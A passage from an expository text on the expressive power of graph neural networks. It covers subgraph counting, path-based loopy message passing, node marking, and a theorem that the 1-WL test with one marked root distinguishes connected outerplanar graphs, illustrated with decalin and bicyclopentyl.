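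The counts are the same for isomorphic graphs, so the network stays exactly invariant, and *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the number of messages per layer stays low. Counting the patterns beforehand is the slow part. There are 2 connected patterns with three nodes, 6 with four and 21 with five, and a search through all sets of $k$ nodes takes on the order of $n^k$ steps. Papp and Wattenhofer point out that practical networks therefore count only selected patterns, such as rings or cliques. Choosing them requires knowing which patterns matter for the task.

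The networks in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Loopy* (Paolino, Maskey and colleagues, 2024) remove the need to choose by hand what to add. Each node also receives messages from the paths that connect two of its neighbours without passing through it, and each such path closes a ring through the node. With paths of up to $r$ edges, the network can count all rings of up to $r + 2$ nodes. So $r = 1$ separates the triangles from the six-ring, and $r = 3$ separates decalin from bicyclopentyl.

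Trees have no such paths, so the method reduces to ordinary message passing on them. Molecules have few, and ZINC12K has 374,000 paths with up to five edges, compared with 598,000 edges. One pass through the training data took about 10 seconds, against 329 for a network based on the 3-WL test, which can also count these rings. Dense graphs have far more paths, and the speed advantage disappears.

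### Marking one node

One can also run the same network once for each node, with that node marked, and combine the results. Marking a node has the same effect as the nitrogen atom, so two layers separate the ring from the triangles. The network stays exactly invariant because every node is marked once and the order of the results does not matter. This takes $n$ runs instead of one, or 25 for a molecule with 25 atoms. Marking a single random node would avoid the extra runs, but the output would then depend on which node was chosen.

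Some earlier methods removed a node in each run instead. Papp and Wattenhofer prove that marking is strictly more powerful. A network can't pass messages through a missing node, and after removing two nodes it can't tell whether they were neighbours.

Marking one node is not enough to tell apart strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, which make up 50 of the BREC pairs. These are regular graphs in which the number of common neighbours of two nodes depends only on whether they are adjacent. Once a node is marked, the test separates the marked node, its neighbours and all other nodes into three classes. Nodes in the same class have the same number of neighbours in each class, so the colouring is stable, and the test cannot distinguish two such graphs with the same parameters.

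Higher-order tests can tell more graphs apart because they colour pairs or larger tuples of nodes. In the numbering of Cai and colleagues, the $k$-dimensional test takes $O(n^{k+1} \log n)$ steps, so even $k = 2$ means about ten billion steps for 1,000 nodes. Memory grows like $n^k$, even for sparse graphs. Papp and Wattenhofer note that non-isomorphic graphs that the two-dimensional test can't tell apart are already hard to find, so most tasks don't need a higher one.

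### One mark is enough for outerplanar graphs

A graph is outerplanar if you can draw it with no crossing edges and every node on the outer boundary. Trees, rings, decalin and bicyclopentyl are all outerplanar. In November 2026 Coste and colleagues proved that the 1-WL test distinguishes any two non-isomorphic connected outerplanar graphs if each has one node marked as the root.

For example, suppose we mark one of the two degree-3 carbons in decalin and in bicyclopentyl. In both molecules, two atoms of the type we earlier called C are two steps from the mark. These two atoms are neighbours in bicyclopentyl but not in decalin, so the test tells the molecules apart in round 3.

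The proof shows how to rebuild the graph from the table of class sizes and neighbour counts that the test produces. If only one connected outerplanar graph fits a table, two different ones cannot share it. The main steps are as follows:

1. Only the root has its colour, so the stable colour of any other node determines its distance from the root.
2. Cut the graph into blocks, which are the largest pieces that stay connected when any one node is removed. In an outerplanar graph, each block is a single edge or a ring with some non-crossing chords.
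3. In each block, either all nodes have different colours, or the block has a mirror symmetry that preserves the colours and fixes the node nearest the root. In the symmetric case each colour occurs at most twice.
4. A block without repeated colours can be copied directly from the table. A symmetric block consists of two copies of a piece of the table, joined at the node nearest the root and possibly at the opposite end.
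5. Working inwards from the outermost blocks, the neighbour counts determine how many copies of each block hang from a node. The graph can then be built outwards from the root.

In decalin with a marked carbon r, the ten atoms have six colours. In the table, these colours form a ring r–b–c–c′–b′–s, where s is the other carbon of degree 3. Joining two copies of this ring at r and s gives two six-rings that share the edge rs, which is decalin. In bicyclopentyl, the colours r, b and c form a path, and each c atom has a neighbour of its own colour. Joining two copies of this path at r and adding an edge between the two c atoms gives a five-ring.

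Step 3 is the hard part. Its proof takes more than thirteen pages, and Coste and colleagues also checked it with the proof assistant Rocq.

No artificial mark is needed if the stable colouring of each graph contains a colour that occurs only once, and node features often provide such a colour. Otherwise, one can mark each node in turn and compare the results, which separates all outerplanar graphs.

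The test does need some form of root, however. Coste and colleagues give two connected outerplanar graphs that it cannot distinguish without a root, although one has two triangles and the other has none. The theorem also applies only to comparisons between outerplanar graphs. Even with marked nodes, there is an outerplanar graph that the test cannot distinguish from a graph in the slightly larger class of series-parallel graphs.

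Coste and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to graphs with repeated edges, which could represent double bonds, and whether the two-dimensional test distinguishes all planar graphs. The theorem also does not guarantee correct answers at individual nodes. In some rooted outerplanar graphs, two nodes share a colour although no symmetry maps one to the other, so a network can recognise the whole graph without being able to tell those two nodes apart.
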